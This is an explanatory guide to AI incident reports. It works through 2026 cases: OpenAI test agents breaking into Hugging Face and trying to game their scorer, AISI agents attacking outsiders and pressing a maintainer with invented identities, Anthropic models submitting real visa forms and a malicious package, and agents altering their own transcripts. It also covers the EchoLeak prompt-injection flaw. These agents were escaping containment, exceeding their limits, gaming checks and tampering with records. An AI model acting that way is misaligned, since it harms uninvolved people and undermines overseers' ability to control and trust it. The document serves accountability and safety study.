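# How to write and read AI incident reports so that they teach the right lessons

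## What an AI incident report is and what it is for

An AI incident report is a written account, for people who were not there, of an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unwanted action. Hospitals, airlines and software companies have written such accounts of their own failures for decades, but AI incident reports are newer. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, still described "AI incident" as an emerging term. By the autumn of 2026 AI companies had published long accounts of what their own systems had done on other people's computers, and three US government agencies had asked for more in their guidance. The name now covers anything from a database entry of about 500 characters to a 91-page investigation, and the writers of these reports want different things from them.

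### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts events by whether harm has happened. An AI incident has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not. In July 2026, AI models being tested at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That is an incident under this definition and nearly every other. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, gives altered stop signs as an example of a hazard. Researchers showed that slight alterations to a sign can fool an image-recognition system, but nobody has yet used such alterations to cause a crash.

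A near miss lies between the two. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a bank employee who steps in when a person is about to send money to a fraudster who has cloned someone's voice. Their database classes this as an incident, whereas Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. Atherton and McGregor also require that something outside the system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerously moving robot therefore counts, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually does not. This report uses a wider definition, in which a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a safeguard. Other operators have good reason to want to hear about a safeguard that only just worked.

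A case from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows why people still argue over these boundaries. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's public site instead. It submitted 20 partly completed visa applications this way, in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

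Whether the visa forms case was an incident depends on the definition. Perset and Aranda's definition requires a harm, and it is hard to name one here, so under that definition the case was at most a hazard. Atherton and McGregor's near-harm rule requires a harm that something outside the system prevented, and that is also hard to name. But the guidance that the three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 suggests that the case was an incident. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises it, a "control incident" occurs when an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer thinks the visa forms case looks a lot like that, and he seems right, though people could disagree about whether the actions were "significant".

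The underlying disagreement is over whether an incident is defined by its outcome or by the model's conduct. Someone compensating victims cares about the outcome, while someone who has to guess what the model will do next time, on a site where submitting a form has consequences, cares about the conduct. The broad sense of "incident" used here covers both, so the visa forms count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists another unsettled question, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so the twenty forms could be counted either way.

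### Agents, transcripts, sandboxes and flags

The main cases all involve agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's instructions, its actions and what the tools returned. If the developer keeps it, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) likens this to thinking aloud. The chain of thought is often the best evidence of why an agent did something, but it is imperfect because the written reasoning may not show what drove the action.

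Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from their own network and the internet to contain whatever the agent does. Sandboxes usually allow some outside access. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explained that its agents needed to install software packages, so the company let them reach an internal server that stored copies of packages from outside.

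Much of this testing takes the form of capture-the-flag exercises, which come from security training. The organiser puts a secret string of characters, the flag, where contestants should be able to reach it only by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Producing the flag counts as proof that a contestant exploited the flaw, but the proof is weak if there is another way to get the flag. This matters a great deal in the Hugging Face case, where the agents were working on a set of such exercises named ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, in order to measure the most the models could do.

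### The disclosures of July to October 2026

The main cases became public within four months. Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, and OpenAI followed on 21 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its incident on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, a date that Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) confirms. Hugging Face published its post-mortem on 29 July. OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation both appeared on 26 August, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* collects the company's further updates up to September. Anthropic published its account of its models' actions on live websites in early October, a few days before the federal guidance. Events can happen long before they are disclosed. ABC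 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that one event Anthropic made public in October had happened on 18 July.

### Five documents with one name

People call at least five different documents incident reports, and the Hugging Face case produced good specimens of most of them.

The first notice comes out within days. OpenAI (2026) published its notice the day after it connected its own models to the break-in, described the findings as preliminary, and added dated updates as it learned more. Security teams who may have the same problem need such a notice most. They have to decide quickly whether to change passwords, take a server offline or search their logs, so a rough account right away is more useful to them than a correct one a month later.

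The party that ran the system writes a full technical report once it has had time to investigate. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, goes back to training runs in May, and ends with a plan of changes and a table of technical events. This kind of report is mainly for engineers at other laboratories who run similar tests. They might have to decide, for instance, whether many agents can safely share one login to a package server. OpenAI's agents shared one and used it to leave each other messages.

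In an independent investigation, outsiders examine the evidence. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a combined six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They mainly examined the agents' actions and reasoning between 7 and 13 July. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned fixes, and they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. A regulator or rival laboratory reads such an investigation to decide how much of the company's explanation to believe. These readers need to notice its scope, because the investigators' silence about OpenAI's response does not imply approval.

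A database entry is much shorter. In the AI Incident Database, it is usually one neutral paragraph on what happened, what part the AI system played and who was harmed, with links to the sources. Atherton and McGregor stress that the entry records public allegations and is not a judgment on whether they are true. In the database's terms, which can confuse newcomers, an "incident report" is a source document, such as a newspaper article, and the entry itself is an "incident ID". Researchers and officials use these entries to see what kinds of event recur and to decide which deserve a closer look, but an entry is a poor basis for deciding why a particular event happened.

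Press accounts help the general public and the politicians who answer to it decide whether to worry and what to demand. The better ones also analyze the source documents. Forlini compared those by OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators, and pointed out that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents and that its report contained none of the code that Hugging Face had included. Press coverage can also obscure the differences between incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained that people had lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected earlier tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had turned internet access on deliberately. Preventing a repeat would require a different change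 in each case.

### What a report is for

Officials often use the phrase even more narrowly. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, "incident reporting" means only a formal notification to a government authority within a fixed period, while the exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and governments is called "information sharing". Few documents keep the two separate. Sidhu and colleagues compared the reporting templates of the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The templates ask for different technical detail, which Sidhu and colleagues attributed to a lack of consensus about what reports are for.

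A report may be meant to teach others, hold someone to account, satisfy a law, or warn the public. One passage in OpenAI's technical report shows how much these purposes differ. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

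An engineer at another company who wanted to learn from this incident would ask what the responders could see and why it looked tolerable, because the engineer's own staff may one day see the same thing. A court or a board of directors would ask who had the authority to stop the test and what that person knew. A compliance officer would ask whether the event met a legal definition and when the reporting period began. Someone trying to warn the public would start with the two weeks. OpenAI wrote one sentence about the staff's advice and said it was separately reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents.

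Accountability and learning are the purposes that conflict most directly. Hoefer observes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is exactly the information that both the next laboratory and a plaintiff or prosecutor need. The National Law Review article, written by a lawyer, advises companies to run investigations and after-action reports under the direction of counsel where appropriate, to keep the legal protections that can shield such documents from disclosure. This is sensible for the company, but it tends to keep the most instructive parts of these documents from everyone else.

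Legal compliance narrows a report in another way, since a company writing to satisfy a statute has little reason to report anything the statute doesn't cover. The EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, leaves out near misses. Filing early also limits what a report can establish about causes. Sidhu and colleagues note that under the European Commission's template, companies at first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, and give definitive causes in a final report.

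Accounts meant to warn the public tend to focus on what might have happened. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that many people had called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and wrote that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. That is fair to tell the public, but an engineer can do little with it. The aim of warning the public also affects who appears as the main actor. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions to build agents to find exploits and then place them in flawed or permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stressed that in the same events agents from several developers kept taking routes that nobody had authorised.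 Both descriptions fit the facts, but Mitchell's draws attention to the people who designed the test and Hobbhahn's to how developers train models.

One response is to assign each purpose of reporting to a different institution. CSET has argued for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent agency, modeled on transport investigation boards, that would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. This would help only up to a point, because every version of a report relies on the same facts, and a company that fears a lawsuit will also be careful about what it tells an investigator.

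### When a report teaches

Learning is the easiest of these purposes for a reader to judge from the published report alone. A workable test is whether a reader elsewhere can change a decision because of the report and could also discover if its explanation was wrong. Neither a long report nor a severe event guarantees that both conditions are met, and a report on a close call in which nobody lost anything may pass the test when a report on a disaster does not.

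Security teams could act on OpenAI's first notice at once because it disclosed that the agents had reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the package server. OpenAI named the product a week later. It also explained the attack, saying that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. But the notice and its early updates quoted no transcripts and described nothing that would have counted against this explanation, so outsiders could not check it.

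Five weeks later Wijk and colleagues, who had over a thousand transcripts, reached a different view. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of finding each other. At Hugging Face, they mostly seemed to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting flags they had not earned. The investigators published their methods, the limits of their access, counts, and excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so another team with the same transcripts can check their conclusions.

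The two explanations call for different fixes. A laboratory that believed the July version would hide its answer keys better. If the August version is right, that would have done little good, and the laboratory should instead examine its scorer and the impossible tasks that led the agents to look for a way around the scorer.

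## What the report must contain

Outside investigators could correct OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in because they had the agents' transcripts. Most readers of an incident report will never see the transcripts, so they depend on what the writer included and tend to fill gaps with whatever seems normal to them. Ten items cover most of what these readers need, and it is fairly easy to predict what they will wrongly conclude if any one is missing.

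### The contents, in order

A report should begin with the exact version of the model and of its scaffolding, the code that passes inputs to the model and acts on its outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends including this in every report so that investigators can link incidents involving the same system and reproduce the event. A product name is not specific enough. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users excessively. A report that named only "GPT-4o" could have led readers to blame the model in general for the fault of one update. Leaving out the scaffolding can also mislead readers. If a coding agent leaves a bug in place because the scaffolding passed it only some of the error messages, a reader who doesn't know that may conclude that the model can't code.

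The report must also include the model's instructions, including the system prompt, which is the text a developer puts before the user's messages. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Anyone who had seen only the conversations would probably have blamed the training data. Readers without the instructions can also make the opposite mistake and assume that someone asked for the harm when no one did.

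If the report leaves out the agent's tools and permissions, readers mistake access for ability. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made changes that left the machine unusable. That took no special skill, because the user had given it the access. The report should cover what each tool let the agent do, and whether the agent was given its accounts and passwords or obtained them itself.

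The report needs a separate entry for safeguards, with each one marked "on" or "off". Without it, some readers will assume that the product they use at work would behave the same way, and others will think a safeguard failed when nobody had switched it on.

The timeline needs to show when the incident started, when it was detected and when it ended, since a single date doesn't show how long it went on before anyone noticed. Even these dates can be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template doesn't define "end date", so it could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. How the incident was detected matters as much as when. If a company writes only that it "identified" an incident, readers will assume, often wrongly, that its monitoring caught it. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied incidents in generative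 AI cloud services and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them.

A report should describe both the harm that occurred and the harm that nearly occurred. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper for CSET, gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. A report that said only that no harm occurred would be accurate, but readers would conclude that the car was safe. The report should also make clear how small any actual damage was, because readers may otherwise imagine a catastrophe.

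The writer then has to explain what limited the damage. Dixon and Frase argue that near misses can reveal the conditions that prevented harm, which others can then strengthen. In the car's case, nobody was hurt because the road was empty. Nobody can strengthen that condition, but a reader who doesn't know about the empty road will assume the car prevented the harm.

Readers need the number of runs examined to turn a count of incidents into a rate. If a report describes one alarming run and gives no total, some readers will think that agents do this all the time and others will dismiss it as a fluke. It also helps to know how closely anyone looked, since searching a thousand transcripts for a keyword is a much weaker check than reading them.

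The report ends with a list of what nobody yet knows. Without it, readers assume that anything left unmentioned was ruled out, for instance that someone checked for other victims and found none.

### Three published proposals

Ezell and colleagues, Dixon and Frase, and Sidhu and colleagues have each proposed what incident reports should contain. Their proposals differ mainly because the reports are meant for different purposes.

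Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors such as training and scaffolding, contextual factors such as the task and the tools, and "cognitive errors", meaning visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act. For each kind, they identify the evidence an investigator would need to confirm it. Because much of that evidence is sensitive, they include only redacted logs, the exact system version and a description of the tools in the report. The developer keeps the complete logs, a history of changes to the system and a record of each tool's state in case investigators ask for them.

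Dixon and Frase start with harm so that officials can compare incidents across industries and set priorities. They list seven types of harm and seven factors in its severity, including how long it lasted and how many people it could have reached. Their technical entry is less detailed, consisting of the system card, model card and datasheet, which describe a system, a model and a dataset in general. Those documents may be enough for one of their own examples, a face-recognition system that misidentifies some groups of shoppers more than others, because the fault lies in how the system performs overall. A report on an agent needs more, since none of these documents would show what instructions the agent received that day.

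Sidhu and colleagues are more concerned with how people fill in the form. Their five principles are that a report should be iterative (it comes in linked stages), pragmatic (the first stage requests only what a reporter can reasonably supply), epistemically transparent (reporters mark what they are unsure of), unambiguous in its questions, and analysable by computer. Any writer could copy the order of their template today. Reporters first describe what the system observably did, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and then put suspected causes in a separate box at the end.

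| Item | Ezell and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Exact model and system version, runtime settings | System card, model card, datasheet | Model name and version |
| Instructions | Prompts, in redacted logs | Goals and purpose only | "Actual use", in free text |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool, its version and what it allows | None | Autonomy and connected tools |
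| Safeguards | Logs of filters, kept for investigators | Existing safeguards and policies | Relevant safeguards, in free text |
| Timeline | Timestamps, kept for investigators | Start and end | Start, detection and end |
| Detection | None | Who reported it | Date, and who reported it |
| Harm and near harm | None | Types, severity, near misses | Types, people affected, cost |
| What limited the damage | None | Incident response | Relevant mitigations, in free text |
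| Runs examined | None | None | None |
| What is unknown | None | None | Boxes for known, estimated or unknown |

The list by Ezell and colleagues is the best starting point for a report on an agent incident, but it has no entry for harm. Adding the harm entries from Dixon and Frase and the uncertainty marks from Sidhu and colleagues fills most of the gaps. None of the three proposals includes the number of runs examined, probably because all three groups were thinking of products in public use, where the total is hard to determine. But most of the incidents of summer 2026 happened in tests, where someone can count the runs.

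### Known, estimated or unknown

A blank box can mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that a lawyer took the answer out. Marking each entry as known, estimated or unknown separates at least some of these cases. It also lets a company publish a rough figure early, labelled as an estimate, and revise it later without anyone having to treat the first figure as a mistake or a lie. Researchers who later count incidents can leave out the estimates.

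This matters even for simple facts such as dates. AISI dates the start of its own incident to 25 July 2026, but the AI Incident Database gives 26 July. The later date may be a mistake or the day the most serious run began. A reader can't tell which, because the database's date has no mark.

Sidhu and colleagues put the three boxes on only six entries in their template: the three dates, the numbers of users and of non-users affected, and the economic damage. There is a good case for adding them to every other entry too. For example, "safeguards off" might come from a configuration file or from an engineer's memory of how the team usually ran things, and the configuration file is much better evidence.

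A company that would rather not count the people it affected can mark the number "unknown". A line of explanation beside each mark makes this harder. Beside "unknown", the writer should say what record or test would settle the question, and beside "known", where the fact came from.

### Short forms, full accounts and stages

Filling in all ten entries, each with a mark and a source, is a lot of work, which tends to discourage people from reporting. Dixon and Frase therefore prefer simple categories to sophisticated ones, and would let the public use a shorter form covering little more than what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances.

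Short forms lose the details that engineers need. Ezell and colleagues cite other researchers' example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. Unexpected braking caused one, and a misread stop sign caused the other. A short form could easily record both as collisions with the same technical cause, and readers wouldn't know what to fix.

Even a fairly informative public account can fall short in this way. In 2025 researchers found a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would leak private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories explained what had gone wrong. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden text from its user's requests,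 or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Those faults need different fixes, and without the logs outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft fixed the right one.

Adding large free-text boxes helps less than one might hope, since Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers. *AI Incident Collection*, by Frase and Dixon, recommends gathering structured and unstructured data together, which is sensible but also lengthens the form.

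It is better to collect the information in stages than to require it all at once. Legal deadlines are already a reason to do this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and 15 days otherwise. California's law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Nobody can finish a causal analysis in two days. In the scheme that Sidhu and colleagues propose, the initial report identifies the AI system and gives its use, the main types of harm, their approximate scale and the suspected causes. Later reports add technical detail and a full causal analysis if the case warrants them. The body receiving the reports assigns a number that links them all, and the reporting system records when each was submitted.

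Publishing in stages also has a drawback. The first version gets most of the attention, so readers may keep believing a wrong guess about the cause. OpenAI's early explanation of the Hugging Face break-in circulated for five weeks before the outside investigators published a different one. A follow-up should therefore open with what has changed since the last version.

The first stage should include an order to preserve the logs of users' inputs and the model's outputs. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic deleted these after 30 days by default, but kept them for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a similar rule, a company that files a brief report on the second day and starts its causal analysis in the sixth week may already have deleted the logs.

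### AISI's report, item by item

AISI disclosed its incident in a public post and a longer technical report. It had been running capture-the-flag exercises on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in order to compare a new range with an existing one. Some of the agents took actions on the live internet against people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used invented identities to press a maintainer of the project to accept it. The maintainer refused. Applying the marks of Sidhu and colleagues to AISI's two documents gives roughly this:

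| Item | What AISI reported in August 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in configurations not on public sale | Known |
| Instructions | The exact prompt, and the fact that some runs had a misconfigured one | Known, but the post has no count of misconfigured runs |
| Tools and permissions | Open internet access, which AISI allowed on purpose | Known |
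| Safeguards | Developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off | Known |
| Timeline | Unsanctioned actions from 25 to 28 July, and a 34.5-hour timeline for the main run | Known |
| Detection | General security monitoring, on the morning of 28 July | Known |
| Harm and near harm | No real-world harm found, some limited effects | Estimated |
| What limited the damage | A maintainer's refusal, and a member of the public who tested the code in isolation | Known |
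| Runs examined | All 122, by automated scanning and expert reading | Known for this evaluation, unknown for earlier ones |
| What is unknown | Whether the agent recognised its targets as real people, and how likely such behaviour is elsewhere | Unknown |

The entry on instructions has already been useful. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, noted that AISI had printed the exact prompt, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done, and concluded from reading it that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. That is debatable, because GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service, even if they broke none of AISI's rules. But Schneier could make the argument, and others can dispute it, only because AISI published the wording. The prompt also helps readers interpret Out-Law's headline, *UK security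 body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The attacks were unprompted in the sense that nobody told the agents to go after outsiders, but AISI had told them to break into a network and, by its own account, had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

The public post is weakest on the misconfigured prompts. AISI wrote that in "a number of runs" the faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thought that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, but added that in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. In the post, AISI does not say how many of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions had misconfigured prompts. Other testers should check their prompts before anything else if the number was nine, but the prompts are a side issue if it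 was two.

AISI was clear about permissions and safeguards, and it stressed that no agent had broken out of its sandbox. Without those entries, most readers would have assumed another escape like the one at OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison, who read AISI's technical report the day after the disclosure, was most surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that and the disabled filters.

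AISI also explained why the agents had open internet access. They needed to download tools, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A tick-box form would not have captured this explanation, which may be the most useful part of the post for another testing team. AISI's account of its usual practice is confusing, though. It described open internet access as standard in its cyber testing, but later in the post wrote that all its other evaluations already used fine-grained network controls. Perhaps "other" meant evaluations outside cybersecurity.

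To judge detection, a reader needs to know both how long the unsanctioned actions went unnoticed and how quickly they were stopped after the alert. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days earlier. The alert came from general monitoring, as Scientific American correctly reported, which detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Other testers who read only the one-hour figure would have concluded that ordinary security monitoring is enough, whereas AISI concluded that it needed monitoring built to watch evaluations as they ran.

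Harm is "estimated" because AISI said only that it knew of none, and what it knew depends on how hard anyone looked. The two documents also differ in emphasis. The post says that a member of the public suspected the code and opened it safely in an isolated environment, while the technical report says that the agent briefly had access to that environment. This was more than a failed attempt, though hardly a disaster, and AISI acknowledged limited real-world effects. The harm entry is awkward to fill in, and the AI Incident Database lists software developers among the parties allegedly harmed in the same record that reports no real-world harm. AISI wrote more frankly about what had limited the damage, saying that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it.

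The report must also present its counts carefully. AISI explained that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mostly from one sustained effort by one agent, so they should not be counted as 19 separate incidents. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, whose two actions both came from a single run. AISI found no such actions in the other 44 runs, which used five other models. As of August, AISI had examined only these 122 runs for this incident, and it had begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

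The most important "unknown" is whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI called its evidence mixed and its analysis unfinished, and said it was arranging an independent review by METR. In November, AISI's follow-up on the question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), replayed parts of the run with altered information. Because AISI had left the question open in August, the paper could add to the first account without retracting any of it.

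## Reconstructing what happened from the records

AISI's 122 transcripts were few enough for experts to go through, but the Hugging Face break-in left over a thousand relevant transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. Nobody can read that much, so the account of what happened depends on which parts investigators looked at and how they chose them.

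Investigators first preserve the records, then search them for the relevant ones, take a random sample to estimate how much the search missed, cross-check against other sources, date the events, and finally read the decisive passages by hand. In practice they repeat these steps, because the sample often shows that they need more data.

### Preserving the records

Different people hold different parts of the record. Transcripts show what one agent did and wrote, server logs show what reached a machine regardless of who sent it, and the staff who ran the test remember how they set it up. Victims also hold logs, but may not know they are worth keeping. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had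 noticed the intrusion.

Records copied soon after an incident are more reliable because there has been less time for anyone to alter them. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and during that week agents had got further into OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of some of the transcripts. They thought it unlikely that the copy of the message board was missing anything important, but they couldn't rule it out.

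The model is also part of the record. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and after the incident OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and closed it to research. That was understandable, since the model had just attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could not question the model or rerun it from a chosen point in a transcript. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

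### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July for a visit meant to last two days. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

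OpenAI had chosen these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a natural way to start because it leads straight to the worst behaviour, but the choice of search terms depends on an assumption about what the incident was. The search could miss an agent that spent two days organising the work that led up to the break-in if its transcript contained none of the keywords.

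On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how much of the attack on Hugging Face their transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They could trace only three of the messages. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Because tracing sometimes fails even when the transcript is there, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts existed in the collection for roughly 30% of the messages about the attack.

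Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 48%, while the larger sample narrows the range to roughly 20% to 30%, before any allowance for failed traces. But even the sample of 15 was enough to show that most of the activity was probably missing, which the investigators needed to know before they published anything.

OpenAI invited them back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300. This time the selection rule covered every ExploitGym run by either of the two models involved, between 7 and 13 July, that contained the board's location followed by the two letters with which agents began their messages. This rule finds more runs and is easier to defend, because an outsider can understand it in one sentence and it requires no prior view about which agents mattered.

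The investigators' findings changed substantially as they collected more data. After the first visit, they wrote that they could draw no confident conclusions. After the second, they could describe the kinds of message on the board and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. The third set of data let them identify the writer and readers of most messages, and so put the agents' large joint projects in order.

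The term "PHASEONE" appeared often in the messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to others. They estimated that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. A report published in early August could easily have mistaken this coordinator for a project phase.

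### How complete the final set was

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the larger set, again with 100 random messages. An AI agent working for them found the exact action that had written 93 of the messages. In the text, they report that it identified the likely source of six more, but their table lists seven, plus one it could not trace, for a total of 101. The error is harmless, but adding up the figures is one of the few checks that a reader without the transcripts can make.

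They concluded from this test that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because an agent in the set can have hours of work missing from its transcript. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost their recent history when the agent's container, the isolated software environment it worked in, was reset. A separate calculation put the loss from resets alone at 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the gap between the two figures.

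"Well over 95%" may be slightly generous for a sample of 100. If the true share were exactly 95%, a sample of that size would still contain at most one untraceable message about 4% of the time. The test also covers only the main board, and agents exchanged files and messages elsewhere. The investigators' scans suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic, but a test that starts from messages on the board can't detect an agent that never used it.

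An incident report should explain what its records leave out by stating which dates, channels and agents the data covers, and the size of each gap where that is known. It should also include events that nobody can explain. For example, a large group of agents all stopped at about the same moment around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues wrote that they didn't know why.

### Dating events and cross-checking them

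The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct in the time available. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the agent's steps evenly between those moments.

They then tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours, about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because the test used only places with clock readings on both sides, and those readings tend to cluster. Near the start or end of a transcript, or in a long stretch without clock readings, an estimate could be off by hours, and the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up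 the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

Whether such errors matter depends on the claim. They hardly affect the estimated hour at which hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but they could reverse the apparent order in which two agents had the same idea. One event in the reconstruction seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators suspected a misordered transcript, a bad timestamp or a misclassified event, and did not base any claims on it.

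Mixing time zones also causes mistakes. The investigators gave the agents' actions in UTC and their own visits in Pacific time. They dated the start of the first visit 30 July in the heading but 6:30 pm on 29 July in the text below, a time that was already 30 July in UTC. A timeline that combines a company's logs with a victim's should use a single, labeled time zone.

Dates and other simple facts also need checking against a source outside the original account. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that point, so two parties with separate records agree. In another incident, one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In July the company wrote that the package had been available for roughly an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity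 incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, put this at about 90 minutes, and a correction the next day changed it to less than an hour. The same correction changed the number of neighbouring systems that another model had entered from several to one. The September report was longer and more careful than the quick July account, but its original figure for the package was less accurate. PyPI's own record of the removal would be the obvious place to check.

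Interviews can cover what transcripts cannot, such as how a dataset was put together. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about this and about their impressions of the agents. When they had only the company's word for something, such as that the internal model was never intended for release, they wrote "OpenAI stated", which lets readers give that claim less weight than what the investigators saw for themselves.

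A timeline should also separate what an agent planned from what it did. In one case, an agent had apparently decided to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances at its task. The AI-written analysis didn't make clear whether the agent had run it, and the investigators had already left the building and could no longer check. They disclosed this in a footnote, which is much better than reporting the plan as something the agent did.

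### AI readers and what people can check

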